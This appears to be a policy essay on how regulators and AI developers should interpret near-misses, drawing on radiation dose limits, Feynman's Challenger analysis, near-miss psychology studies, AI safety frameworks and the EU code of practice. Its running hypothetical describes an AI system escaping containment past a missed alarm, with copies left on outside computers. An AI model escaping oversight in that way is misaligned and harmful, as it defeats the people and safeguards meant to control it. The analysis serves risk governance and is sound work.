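The AI incidents of July 2026 may have lowered the level of risk that the public will accept, but no polling organisation appears to have published answers to the same question about acceptable AI risk from both before and after that month.

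Even if a pollster had asked people "How worried are you about AI?" both before and after July, the answers would not show whether their tolerance for risk had fallen. People worry more when they think a catastrophe is more likely, and also when they become less willing to accept one. On Slovic's account, we would expect worry to rise after July even if tolerance had stayed the same.

A pollster would have to fix the probability to distinguish a higher estimate of the risk from a lower tolerance for it. One question could ask whether respondents would permit an AI programme with stated benefits and a 2% chance of mass casualties over ten years. Another could ask how likely they think such a catastrophe is. If support at 2% held steady while the estimated likelihood rose, the public would have raised its estimate of the risk and kept its tolerance. If support at 2% fell, tolerance would have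 dropped, though the pollster would need to ask why to learn whether people's values had changed or only their view of the benefits and the harm. Pollsters who begin now will have a baseline for later incidents, but not for those of July 2026.

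## Why the three responses are confused

After a near-miss, a company may announce a pause, a new rule or a delayed release. Any of the three responses could lead to these actions, so outsiders have to guess whether the people responsible counted the near-miss against a risk allowance, raised their risk estimate or decided to accept less risk. Those people may not have worked out which they did. A pollster can find out whether people's tolerance has fallen by asking about a fixed probability, but nobody can do that with a company's announcement.

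### One order, three possible reasons

Suppose that after the breach in the running example, the regulator orders the developer to cut its yearly risk by about half for the remaining six years. Any of the three responses could lead to this order:

| Response | What the regulator concluded | Hazard rate now | Allowance left | Rate that would last six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting extra risk | Engineers had switched off the monitoring for four months, which added 0.6% | 0.20% a year | 0.60% | 0.10% a year |
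| Re-estimation | Breaches are more frequent than the analysts thought | 0.28% a year | 0.88% | 0.15% a year |
| Lower tolerance | Society will accept only half of the remaining risk | 0.20% a year | 0.60% | 0.10% a year |

The developer has to do much the same work in each case, but the order should end for different reasons. If it rests on a re-estimate, two more years without a breach would help the developer by lowering the estimated breach rate from 0.143 to 0.125 a year. If it rests on the monitoring gap, more years without a breach change nothing, because people have already borne the extra 0.6% risk. If society has lowered its tolerance, better evidence about breaches may help the developer stay within the new limit, but only the people entitled to set the limit can raise it again.

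A pause is even harder to interpret. The regulator may have reached one of these conclusions, or it may have stopped the programme to investigate before reaching any of them. A company may pause because its engineers are busy repairing servers, or because its lawyers want to preserve the logs. An announcement that the pause is "out of caution" is consistent with all of these explanations.

A regulator might also raise the risk estimate because breaches are frequent and lower the tolerance because copies of the AI system proved impossible to remove. But if it does both because of the same breach count, it counts the evidence twice, and the order alone would not show whether it had done so.

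### Limits that combine an estimate with a tolerance

Proxy thresholds cause a deeper confusion, because each one combines a judgement of fact with a judgement of value in a single number. Radiation protection provides the clearest case. An employer can read the dose on a worker's badge but cannot measure the worker's chance of dying of cancer decades later, so the rules limit the dose. If risk rises in proportion to dose, then:

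dose limit = accepted risk ÷ estimated risk per unit of dose

The limit should fall if people accept less risk, and also if scientists discover that each unit of dose is more dangerous.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice most countries draw on for their radiation rules. In 1990 it cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. (Millisieverts measure radiation dose, taking account of biological harm.) Its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer had roughly tripled since its previous full recommendations in 1977, largely because of new studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan.

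| | 1977 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for workers | 50 millisieverts a year | 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years |
| Estimated risk of fatal cancer | 1.25% per sievert | 4% per sievert |
| Estimated risk from one year at the limit | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,250 |

On this arithmetic, the higher risk estimate accounts for the whole 60% cut in the limit, without any stricter attitude to risk. The estimated risk from a year at the new limit was slightly higher than the 1 in 1,600 previously estimated for the old one. To keep the risk at 1 in 1,600, ICRP would have had to set the limit at about 16 millisieverts. Workers at the limit still became safer, because by the 1990 estimate a year at the old limit of 50 millisieverts carried a risk of 1 in 500.

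The arithmetic is too simple to show what risk ICRP was willing to accept, though. It leaves out non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm, and most workers receive far less than the limit. In *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), ICRP said it aimed to take account of both new biological information and "trends in the setting of safety standards", while keeping its advice as stable as the new information allowed. Biological information affects the risk estimate, whereas a trend in safety standards is at least partly a change in the risk people accept, and the figure of 20 millisieverts doesn't show how much each contributed.

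Leaving a proxy threshold unchanged can also change the accepted risk. The United States did not adopt the 1990 recommendations because, as the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) explains, it had just finished a lengthy revision of its own radiation rules and did not want to reopen them. The limit for American workers therefore stayed at 50 millisieverts a year. By ICRP's figures, the risk at that limit had risen from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 500, so the country was accepting about three times as much risk as the earlier estimate implied, without anyone needing to decide that workers should bear more.

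When ICRP replaced its advice with *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), it lowered its estimate of the harm from radiation but kept the workers' limit at 20 millisieverts, so the estimated risk at the limit fell.

### The same ambiguity in AI capability thresholds

A capability threshold works like a dose limit, with a test score in place of the dose. In Campos and colleagues' fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on a test of hacking skill needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of serious economic damage below 1% a year. After a near-miss, the developer could lower the threshold to 50% for either of two reasons. Its analysts may have learned that a model scoring 50% helps attackers as much as they had expected from one scoring 60%, or its managers may now accept a risk of only 0.5% a year.

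The scale of measurement can also change. In 2007 ICRP revised the weighting factors used to calculate doses, so the same exposure could give a different dose in millisieverts. A model's test score can likewise rise because the model has better tools, or fall because testers replaced easy questions with hard ones. A developer might therefore lower its threshold from 60% to 50% only because the test got harder, without changing its risk estimate or the risk it accepts.

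Anyone can calculate the risk at the radiation dose limit by multiplying the limit by ICRP's published estimate of risk per sievert. AI developers publish the threshold but neither the risk that a given score implies nor the risk they accept, so outsiders can't calculate the risk at the threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. One threshold in Google DeepMind's safety framework concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 described this as substantially accelerating progress "(e.g. 2x)" compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

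Google DeepMind may have learned that a doubling was a poor sign of danger, become willing to let research accelerate further before adding safeguards, or kept the same threshold internally and published less about it. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores for defining both thresholds and risk tolerance because of this change and similar ones to its other thresholds. They had only the framework to go on, so they could not attribute the change to one or the other.

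### Near-misses that people judge as successes

Even people who record the estimate and the tolerance separately may misread a near-miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near-misses than from failures because managers treat near-misses as successes and feel safer afterwards.

In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near-miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. Since chance had separated the near-miss from the failure, they were largely judging the manager's luck.

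In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near-misses change what people do next. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated mission, weighing progress against possible damage to a vehicle's wheels. All of them received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attributed this to a lower sense of danger, which they distinguish from the calculated probability of failure.

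The students may have been rational, because a survived near-miss is some evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this as a possible explanation. But the more earlier evidence there is, the smaller this update should be. In the running example, where the earlier estimate had the weight of fifty breaches, one survived breach lowered the conditional probability of catastrophe only from 2% to 1.96%. People who already have a well-supported estimate of the failure rate should hardly change their behaviour because of a few survived near-misses.

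The way a near-miss is presented can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who interpreted a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took fewer precautions, while those who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The settings were a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in the hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Participants had varying amounts of real expertise.

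A developer could accurately describe the breach in the running example in either way. It could report that the emergency shutdown stopped the escaped AI system before anyone was hurt, or that the alarm missed the escape and only the shutdown, which fails one time in five, prevented mass casualties. If company directors react as Tinsley and colleagues' participants did, those who read the first report will be more willing to continue than those who read the second, even if both groups have the same risk estimate.

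### What changes in people's minds

Dillon writes in *Close encounters*, a summary of this research, that she and her colleagues believe a near-miss changes how dangerous an event feels to people, or how bad they think its consequences would be, but not how likely they think it is. On this explanation, someone who takes more risk after a near-miss while accepting the same forecast may not have become more tolerant of risk, even though they appear to have.

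This would explain how people can choose differently without noticing any change in their values. The tolerance was benefit ÷ (benefit + loss), so someone who pictures a smaller loss will accept a higher probability. A person who remembers a hurricane as a night of wind and a few broken branches may agree with the forecaster that the chance of a direct hit is one in ten and still stay home.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, looked for the cause more directly. People told about an earlier near-miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane than people told nothing or told about a near-miss with memorable bad consequences. The groups were about equally willing to take risks in general, but they differed in general optimism, which helped to explain their decisions.

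These results suggest that near-misses change how dangerous people think a situation is, but mostly don't change how much risk they are willing to accept. However, optimism and a feeling of safety aren't risk estimates that anyone can check. A manager who feels safer after a breach may sincerely report that the company's risk estimate hasn't changed and that it accepts no more risk than before, and then approve something they would have refused a month earlier.

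### How far the experiments apply

Expertise may not prevent the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that in a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near-misses involving floods or hurricanes. But much of this research relies on hypothetical scenarios, and people may act differently when a real storm threatens their home.

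De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied a real near-miss in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*. In 2019 they surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida by telephone while forecasters expected Dorian to hit the state. They questioned 255 of the same households again several months after the storm missed. People reported less worry about flooding than during the threat. This is compatible with the near-miss effect, but worry would presumably fall after any storm had gone, and the study did not compare the two ways of presenting a near-miss. Only 12% of the people contacted for the first survey took part, and about half of those were 65 or older.

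An older study found contrary evidence. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated because of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached later that year. According to Dillon, the researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, because the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

Research on farm accidents is also divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some studies in which farmers became more careful after a near-miss and others in which they concluded that severe injury was unlikely and that they had the situation under control.

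Differences between people may explain some of this disagreement. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures whether someone tends to see near-misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. The scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. Two members of a safety committee could read the same incident report and disagree because of their temperaments, although each would probably attribute the disagreement to the facts.

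Some people may also take a lucky escape as a sign that they are lucky. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. People whose wheel stopped close to a large penalty rated themselves as luckier, although the result of one spin does not help predict the next.

The evidence supports the conclusion that people can read the same near-miss as a warning or a reassurance, and that the wording of a report can influence which they choose. It is too mixed to show that near-misses make people reckless in general, but it is enough to make "we reviewed the incident and our view of the risk is unchanged" an unreliable statement, even from someone who means it.

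### What each label costs the developer

The developer also has an interest in the answer. In the running example, its remaining time depends on which response everyone settles on:

| Response to the breach | Years left at the hazard rate then believed |
|---|---|
| The yearly charge already covered it | 6 |
| The hazard rate was 0.28% a year, and past risk needs restating | 3.1 |
| Society now accepts only 1% over the ten years | 1 |

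The mildest label gives the developer almost three more years than re-estimation would, and five more than the lower tolerance would. That label may be correct, since exposure accounting does cover an ordinary breach. But the developer would prefer it whether or not it was correct, so the developer's choice is only weak evidence that it is.

Regulators and critics have interests too. A regulator facing an angry legislature may prefer to lower the accepted risk because that looks firmer than revising the estimate. An opponent of the programme may treat every ordinary breach as proof that the analysts were wrong. But the developer usually writes the first report and knows the most about what happened, so its preference is likely to have the most influence.

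### How NASA classified the damage to Challenger's seals

NASA's handling of the O-rings before the loss of Challenger shows what can happen when a near-miss gets the mildest label. The Shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. On several flights, gas eroded a ring or leaked past it. Those flights returned safely, so each was a near-miss for the loss of the vehicle.

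The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials judged whether Challenger was fit to fly. On an earlier mission, the erosion had gone a third of the way through a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. The officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

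In effect, they counted the erosion against an allowance, as if the damage had used up a third of the margin and left two-thirds. Feynman objected that there was no margin to use up. He compared the rings with a bridge designed to withstand three times its intended load, to allow for flaws in the material or an unexpectedly heavy lorry. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing.

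The designers had not expected the rings to erode, so by the surprise test any erosion was strong evidence against their understanding of the joint. The erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and nobody knew why. The officials could not tell whether the next flight would bring erosion three times as deep.

They did have a mathematical model of the erosion, but it mostly fitted a curve to past data. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. The strength of the gas jet also depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the putty around the joint. And the leaks showed that a ring could fail to seal even when gas had eroded only part of it or none of it, so the depth of erosion was a poor measure of the danger.

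NASA should therefore have re-estimated the risk. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. He pointed out that if the true probability was much higher than the managers' figure, a reasonable number of flights would produce problems and near failures, and that NASA's record contained them.

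### How survival raised the accepted risk

After a shuttle flew safely with a damaged O-ring, officials used that flight as a reason to accept damage on the next one. Feynman noticed that the criteria in NASA's flight readiness reviews often developed a "gradually decreasing strictness". Officials required less justification for a danger once somebody had already accepted it.

He traced this in detail for the turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. NASA had begun with a rule from civil aviation: to certify an engine for a given running time, two sample engines must each run twice that long without failure. Because NASA kept replacing major parts, it applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Inspectors then found cracks in many of the blades of a fuel pump. The earliest had appeared by the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power.

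Civil aviation counted a crack as a failure, so the natural limit would have been half of 1,375 seconds. NASA instead set the limit at the full 1,375 seconds. Some recent tests had found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds, and about two-thirds of the sets of blades that ran longer than 1,375 seconds had cracks. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had yet failed.

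Feynman conceded that the new definition might be reasonable. If cracks always grew slowly, inspectors could find them between flights and replace the blades. Three engines had also run for a long time with cracked blades that did not break. But he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough, and that the safety factor had disappeared while people still claimed to apply the original rule.

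The accepted risk rose because NASA loosened the proxy thresholds without changing its risk estimate. No official had to propose that astronauts bear more risk. Each change looked like a technical decision about seals or blades, and a manager who believed the 1 in 100,000 estimate would have seen little risk to discuss.

### Whether the engineers were following the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation come to regard a departure from its rules or designs as normal because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. In her account, the Challenger disaster had a long incubation period during which people misread, ignored or missed the early warnings.

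Her study is also the best argument against the view that NASA's staff knowingly gambled with the crew. She found that they mostly followed the agency's procedures. Engineers analysed the damage, formal reviews accepted it as a known risk, and officials recorded the decision. Feynman's sources support part of this finding, since he worked from written waivers and from review records that set out the arguments for accepting each flight's risks.

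The reply is persuasive about blame but does less to defend the decision, because a procedure can require people to document a risk without requiring them to ask whether it is larger than they thought. If reviewers ask only whether this amount of erosion is acceptable, and find that a previous review accepted the same amount, everyone can follow the rules while the error persists. A manager under pressure to keep to a launch schedule can also choose a mild label without lying if the standard form already offers "acceptable risk" as an answer.

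NASA (2006), a volume on the history of spaceflight, summarises two later essays that look beyond individual managers. One argues that preventing accidents means changing both NASA's culture and the expectations that outsiders impose on it. The other, by the historian Brown, traces both Shuttle accidents to a gap between the managers who controlled the programme and the engineers who maintained and analysed the vehicle. The two risk estimates Feynman reported, a thousandfold apart, fit Brown's account.

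An organisation's priorities also affect whether its staff recognise near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study, co-authored by Madsen, which found that NASA recognised more near-misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. If the same holds for AI developers, a company in a hurry will report fewer near-misses than a careful one with the same number of breaches, so its record will look better.

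### Safety frameworks that change without explanation

AI developers can change their own criteria as NASA did, and outsiders have less evidence than Feynman had because they usually see only the published document. Two companies revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them, but it left this commitment out of the August version. xAI also changed its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, saying instead that it "may" do so.

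Google DeepMind made several changes besides removing the numbers from its threshold for AI research. Its earlier framework named three internal councils that might oversee decisions, whereas the new one referred to an "appropriate governance function". The company also added a provision allowing it to justify releasing a model by comparing the additional risk with that of competitors' models.

Some of these changes may have been sensible. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may learn that its original commitments were poorly designed, or may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal practices. Such a company may have re-estimated a risk, changed the risk it accepts, or done neither. But they found no clear justification for the changes, and they conclude that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders "cannot easily distinguish" legitimate adaptation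 from weaker commitments. These findings come from two companies' published documents, so they do not show that either company became less safe.

Developers may also have a legal incentive to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company that changes "will" to "may" has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

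Recording reasons is feasible, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to do it. A later revision of Stelling and colleagues' paper contrasts the unexplained changes with version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published extensive reasoning for that decision. Critics may still think the company was wrong to accept the additional risk, but they can see its argument and check the factual claims it relied on.

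## Tests for choosing a response, and the order in which to apply them

A published reason helps outsiders only if the people who wrote it knew which response they were making. After a near-miss, they can find out by asking three questions:

1. Did the risk model in force expect events of this kind, at this rate and this severe? If so, the ordinary charge for exposure already covers the event.
2. Did the event make a different hazard rate, or a path to catastrophe that the model left out, more credible? If so, analysts should re-estimate the risk and restate what the developer has already booked.
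3. Would the people entitled to decide accept less risk even if the estimate had not moved? Only then should they lower the tolerance.

These questions combine methods that nuclear regulators, spaceflight analysts and decision theorists use separately. The combination is a proposal that no regulator appears to have adopted.

### Whether the model expected the event

The surprise test comes first, and it covers an event's kind, its rate and how far it got. In the running example, the breach passes on rate because it had a 33% chance under the analysts' model. It fails if it also got past the alarm, which had only about a 4% chance.

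A cut-off fixed in advance, such as 5%, stops people from deciding afterwards what counts as surprising. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and if a developer tracks many kinds of event, some of its estimates will fail the test by chance. With twenty unrelated kinds of event and a 5% cut-off, the chance of at least one failure in a given period can be as high as 64% even if every estimate is right. A failed test is therefore a reason to examine the model, but it doesn't prove the model wrong.

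The developer also needs a rule for what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or several among the open problems. Three independent breaches in four years had a 0.8% chance under the analysts' model. But if three AI systems escaped through the same hole in one afternoon, the analysts should count one event, because they have seen that path open only once. They may still have underestimated how many systems can use an opening at the same time.

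Missed events distort the count too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If analysts predict the number of all breaches but count only those their monitors catch, a year with more breaches than predicted can look normal.

Passing the surprise test is enough only if the developer was operating as the analysts assumed. If engineers had switched off the monitoring, for example, the developer must record an extra entry against its risk allowance for that period, whatever the answers to the other questions.

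### Whether another explanation became more credible

An event can fail the surprise test without making any rival explanation more credible, as when two unrelated hardware faults happen to coincide.

The opposite case, in which analysts expected that kind of breach but the investigation surprises them, is probably more common. For example, investigators reading the logs may discover that nobody had tested the alarm for two years. Analysts should therefore apply this test to everything the investigation found.

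In the running example, the first two questions seem to give conflicting answers. The breach had a 33% chance, so counting it against the allowance should be enough, and six years remain. Yet the routine update raised the hazard rate to 0.28% a year and left only 3.1 years. The size of this gap depends on how much evidence supported the original estimate. With the equivalent of 100 years of observation behind it, the same update would leave 5.6 years, which is close to six, but with only one year it would leave less than eight months.

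If a near-miss passes the surprise test, the analysts don't have to search for a structural fault in their model. They still have to do the routine update of the risk estimate, and the fairest way is to do this on fixed dates, such as every January, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They then enter an expected breach at the next update, together with the months without incidents. Fixed dates prevent the developer from skipping an update after a bad year and its critics from demanding one only after a bad year.

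### Whether people would accept less risk at the same estimate

The third question is whether the people entitled to set the tolerance would still want a lower limit if the analysts had reported that the hazard rate was unchanged at 0.2% a year.

Someone who answers yes needs a reason other than probability, such as that the harm is harder to undo or that a precaution has become cheaper. Someone whose only reason is that the programme now seems more dangerous is disputing the risk estimate.

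A vivid near-miss makes it difficult to imagine that the risk hasn't changed, so the question is harder to answer honestly than it looks. This is another reason to wait some months before giving a final answer.

### Why the tolerance comes last

The order matters as well as the questions. Analysts should first re-estimate the hazard rate, then restate past exposure, then compare the total with the tolerance already in force. Only after that should anyone consider changing the tolerance. The running example shows how much depends on keeping these steps apart:

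| Response to the breach | Tolerance | Booked so far | Allowance left | Hazard rate from now on | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exposure booking | 2% | 0.80% | 1.20% | 0.20% a year | 6 |
| Re-estimation and restatement | 2% | 1.12% | 0.88% | 0.28% a year | 3.1 |
| Tolerance cut to 1% | 1% | 0.80% | 0.20% | 0.20% a year | 1 |
| Re-estimation and a cut to 1% | 1% | 1.12% | None | 0.28% a year | 0 (overspent by 0.12 percentage points) |
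| Re-estimation and a repair that halves future hazard | 2% | 1.12% | 0.88% | 0.14% a year | 6.3 |

Suppose officials cut the tolerance to 1% the day after the breach, because the programme now looks more dangerous. Three months later, the analysts report that the hazard rate was 0.28% a year all along. The programme has exceeded its allowance and has to stop, although nobody intended that. If the analysts had reported first, the officials would have seen that the new estimate alone had cut the remaining time by almost half. They could then have asked whether they had any further reason to lower the tolerance.

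The developer has to restate its risk estimate before comparing it with the tolerance. Otherwise, it would be using 0.8%, a figure its own analysts no longer believe.

The restated risk should be compared with the old tolerance, so that everyone can see whether the developer kept its promise. After three breaches in four years, the restated risk was 2.16%, above the 2% the developer had agreed to. If officials raised the tolerance to 2.5% before anyone made the comparison, the programme would appear comfortably within its limit. They may have good reasons to raise it, but the public should first learn that the programme had exceeded the old limit.

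A weakness of this order is that officials can tailor the tolerance to the result they want. If they know that a limit of 1% would end the programme and 1.5% would save it, they may choose 1.5% for that reason alone. They can reduce this problem by answering the third question before anyone shows them how many years each limit would leave, but they will probably guess those numbers.

A developer could also use the order to delay, by commissioning one study after another while the old tolerance stays in force. A deadline helps prevent this, because analysts who haven't finished by then must report their best figure and correct it later.

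### When to pause first

The programme may be exposing people to risk while the analysts work through these steps. Whether to pause it depends on how much of the risk allowance it could use up before they finish.

Suppose the analysis will take three months. At 0.28% a year, the programme would use 0.07% out of at least 0.88%, so it can continue. But suppose investigators can't rule out that every AI system the developer runs has access to the same hole, and that the hazard rate is really 6% a year. Three months would then use 1.5%, which is more than the developer had left even before the restatement, so it should stop the programme before doing the analysis.

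An immediate pause also makes sense in some cases without any calculation:

- The event isn't over, for example because copies of the AI system are still running on outside computers.
- Nobody knows whether the safeguard that stopped the breach would work a second time.
- Continued operation would overwrite the logs that investigators need.

Critics who call for a pause should name a mechanism, such as the shared hole, that could make the hazard rate as high as they claim. If any frightening number could justify a pause, the developer would have to pause after every malfunction. The pause can also be narrow. If the breach happened during tests of hacking skill, the developer might stop those tests and leave a translation service running.

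A pause doesn't commit anyone to any of the three responses, but it needs a stated end condition, such as "until we know whether other systems can reach the hole". Without one, people will interpret the pause as whichever response they already favoured.

### Repair is a separate act

A repair lowers the hazard rate from the day it starts working, but it doesn't change the risk people bore before then. In the table, a repair that halves the new hazard rate gives the developer 6.3 years, just enough to finish the programme, but the 1.12% still counts against the allowance.

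A developer that also applied the repaired rate to past years would overstate the time remaining. Four years at 0.14% would total only 0.56%, leaving 1.44%, which would appear to cover 10.3 more years. Four of those years would come from wrongly assuming that the repair had been in place since the programme began.

Reporting only the hazard rate after a repair is a less obvious mistake. If a repair cut the new rate by 29%, back to 0.2% a year, the developer could truthfully announce that its estimate of the yearly risk was the same as before the breach. But its risk allowance would last another 4.4 years instead of six, because the past four years had been riskier than it had recorded. Analysts should therefore report the rates before and after the repair separately.

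The effect of a repair also has to be estimated. If engineers expect a repair to halve the hazard rate but it cuts the rate by only a quarter, the allowance covers 4.2 years. Engineers who have just fixed a fault tend to be confident about the fix, so it seems reasonable to count only the effect they have tested.

Engineers should still close the hole as soon as the investigators have copied the evidence, even if the surprise test later shows that the breach was ordinary. If the society has cut its tolerance to 1% and the restated risk is 1.12%, no repair can bring the total back under the limit.

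### What would undo the decision

Outsiders rarely see the analysts' figures, but they can often apply a reversal test by asking what would have to happen for a restriction to end.

| What would end the restriction | What the restriction rests on |
|---|---|
| The start of a new period with a new allowance | Booked risk |
| New evidence, or a repair that works | The risk estimate |
| A decision by those with authority over the limit | The tolerance |

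If a company says it will resume training once tests show that a new alarm catches 99 escapes in 100, it has acted on a risk estimate. A company that says it will resume when the legislature votes is waiting for a decision on how much risk to accept. If a company says only that it will resume "when we are confident", readers can't tell which of these applies, and a journalist could ask what the company needs to be confident about.

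The test also identifies improper reversals. Suppose society cut its tolerance from 2% to 1% because a catastrophe would be harder to undo than it had thought. Two years without an incident may lower the estimated breach rate, but they are not evidence that the catastrophe would be easier to undo. A developer that returns to a 2% limit because "things have been stable" has restored a tolerance it had no authority to set.

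A new period adds a new total for new exposure, while restoring a tolerance changes the limit on a period that has already begun. The two can look alike because the society in the running example would also have to decide, when a new period starts, whether to permit another 2% for the next ten years.

### When the answers conflict or nobody has numbers

One finding can affect both the estimate and the tolerance. If investigators learn that nobody can remove copies of an escaped AI system, a breach is more likely to end in catastrophe than the society assumed, and the catastrophe might also kill more people. The society can legitimately raise the estimate and lower the tolerance, provided that analysts justify the higher probability and officials separately justify the greater harm.

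Analysts may also disagree about how far to trust the original estimate, and so about whether the programme has 5.6 years left, 3.1 years or less than eight months. It is often more useful to work out when such a disagreement will start to matter than to argue about who is right. Here, all the analysts agree that the allowance covers the next seven months, so they don't have to settle the question yet. If those months pass without another breach, even the most worried analyst will estimate that the allowance covers about seven more.

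The choice is harder when a developer never wrote down how often it expected breaches, which is the usual case for AI today. Such a developer can't claim that it already counted the event against its risk allowance, because it never counted any expected breaches. By default, it should re-estimate the risk, even though the result will be rough. This could be a lot of work if it applied to every malfunction, but it applies only to events on a path to a named catastrophe. The first analysis also produces a prediction that the developer can compare with the next event.

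Without numbers, people can still ask rough versions of the same questions:

- Had anyone listed this path before the event?
- Did the safeguard that stopped it do so in the way its designers intended?
- Would the people who approved last year's work have approved it if they had known what they know now?

The last question is a crude form of restatement. If the answer is no, the programme exposed people to more risk than anyone had accepted, though nobody can say how much more.

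### The European code treats near-misses as evidence

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to these tests than any other rules now in place for advanced AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

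The glossary of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines a near-miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A serious incident can be a single death, so the definition covers much more than near-misses for a catastrophe. It can also exclude some of those. The chapter sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so the breach in the running example would probably count as a serious incident rather than a near-miss. The company would then report the harm it did, and might say little about how close it came to mass casualties.

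Measure 1.3 of the chapter, on updating safety frameworks, requires a company to assess its framework at least every twelve months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. One example of such grounds is a near-miss that probably indicates an unacceptable risk, even if it involved another company's similar model. The assessment covers whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. The first check roughly corresponds to looking for a wrong estimate, and the second to looking for a departure from the assumed conditions.

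Any update needs a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the update.

Measure 7.6 applies to the report a company writes about each model before releasing it. The company must update this report if something materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and near-misses are again an example. It must then repeat the full risk assessment where earlier parts no longer hold. Measure 7.2 requires the report to list in advance the foreseeable conditions in which the company's case would fail, so a company that follows the code carefully will already have written part of its surprise test.

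Measure 4.1 of the code requires each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of model capability, and to add a safety margin. The measure doesn't mention near-misses. A company must consider what it learned from them when it decides whether a model meets the criteria, but the code doesn't name them as a reason to change the criteria.

The safety margin has to reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been and whether someone could circumvent the safeguards, so a near-miss that exposed a bad assessment is a good reason to widen it. The company would then stop at a lower capability score, and outsiders might conclude that it accepts less risk, when it has only become less sure of its estimates.

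Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds a risk unacceptable is to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and then assess the risk again. This is consistent with pausing first when the danger is urgent, and it separates fixing the problem from re-estimating the risk.

However, the code doesn't require companies to add up risk over time, so they have no total to restate. Measure 3.4 lets them express an estimate in words such as "unlikely". Such an estimate can't fail a surprise test unless the company also says how many events a year would be too many. The code also doesn't require a separate report for a near-miss. The AI Office may hear of one through an updated model report, which has only a "reasonable" deadline, or as background in a serious-incident report. An unreleased model may have no model report to update.

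### California and New York mostly treat incidents as harm

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

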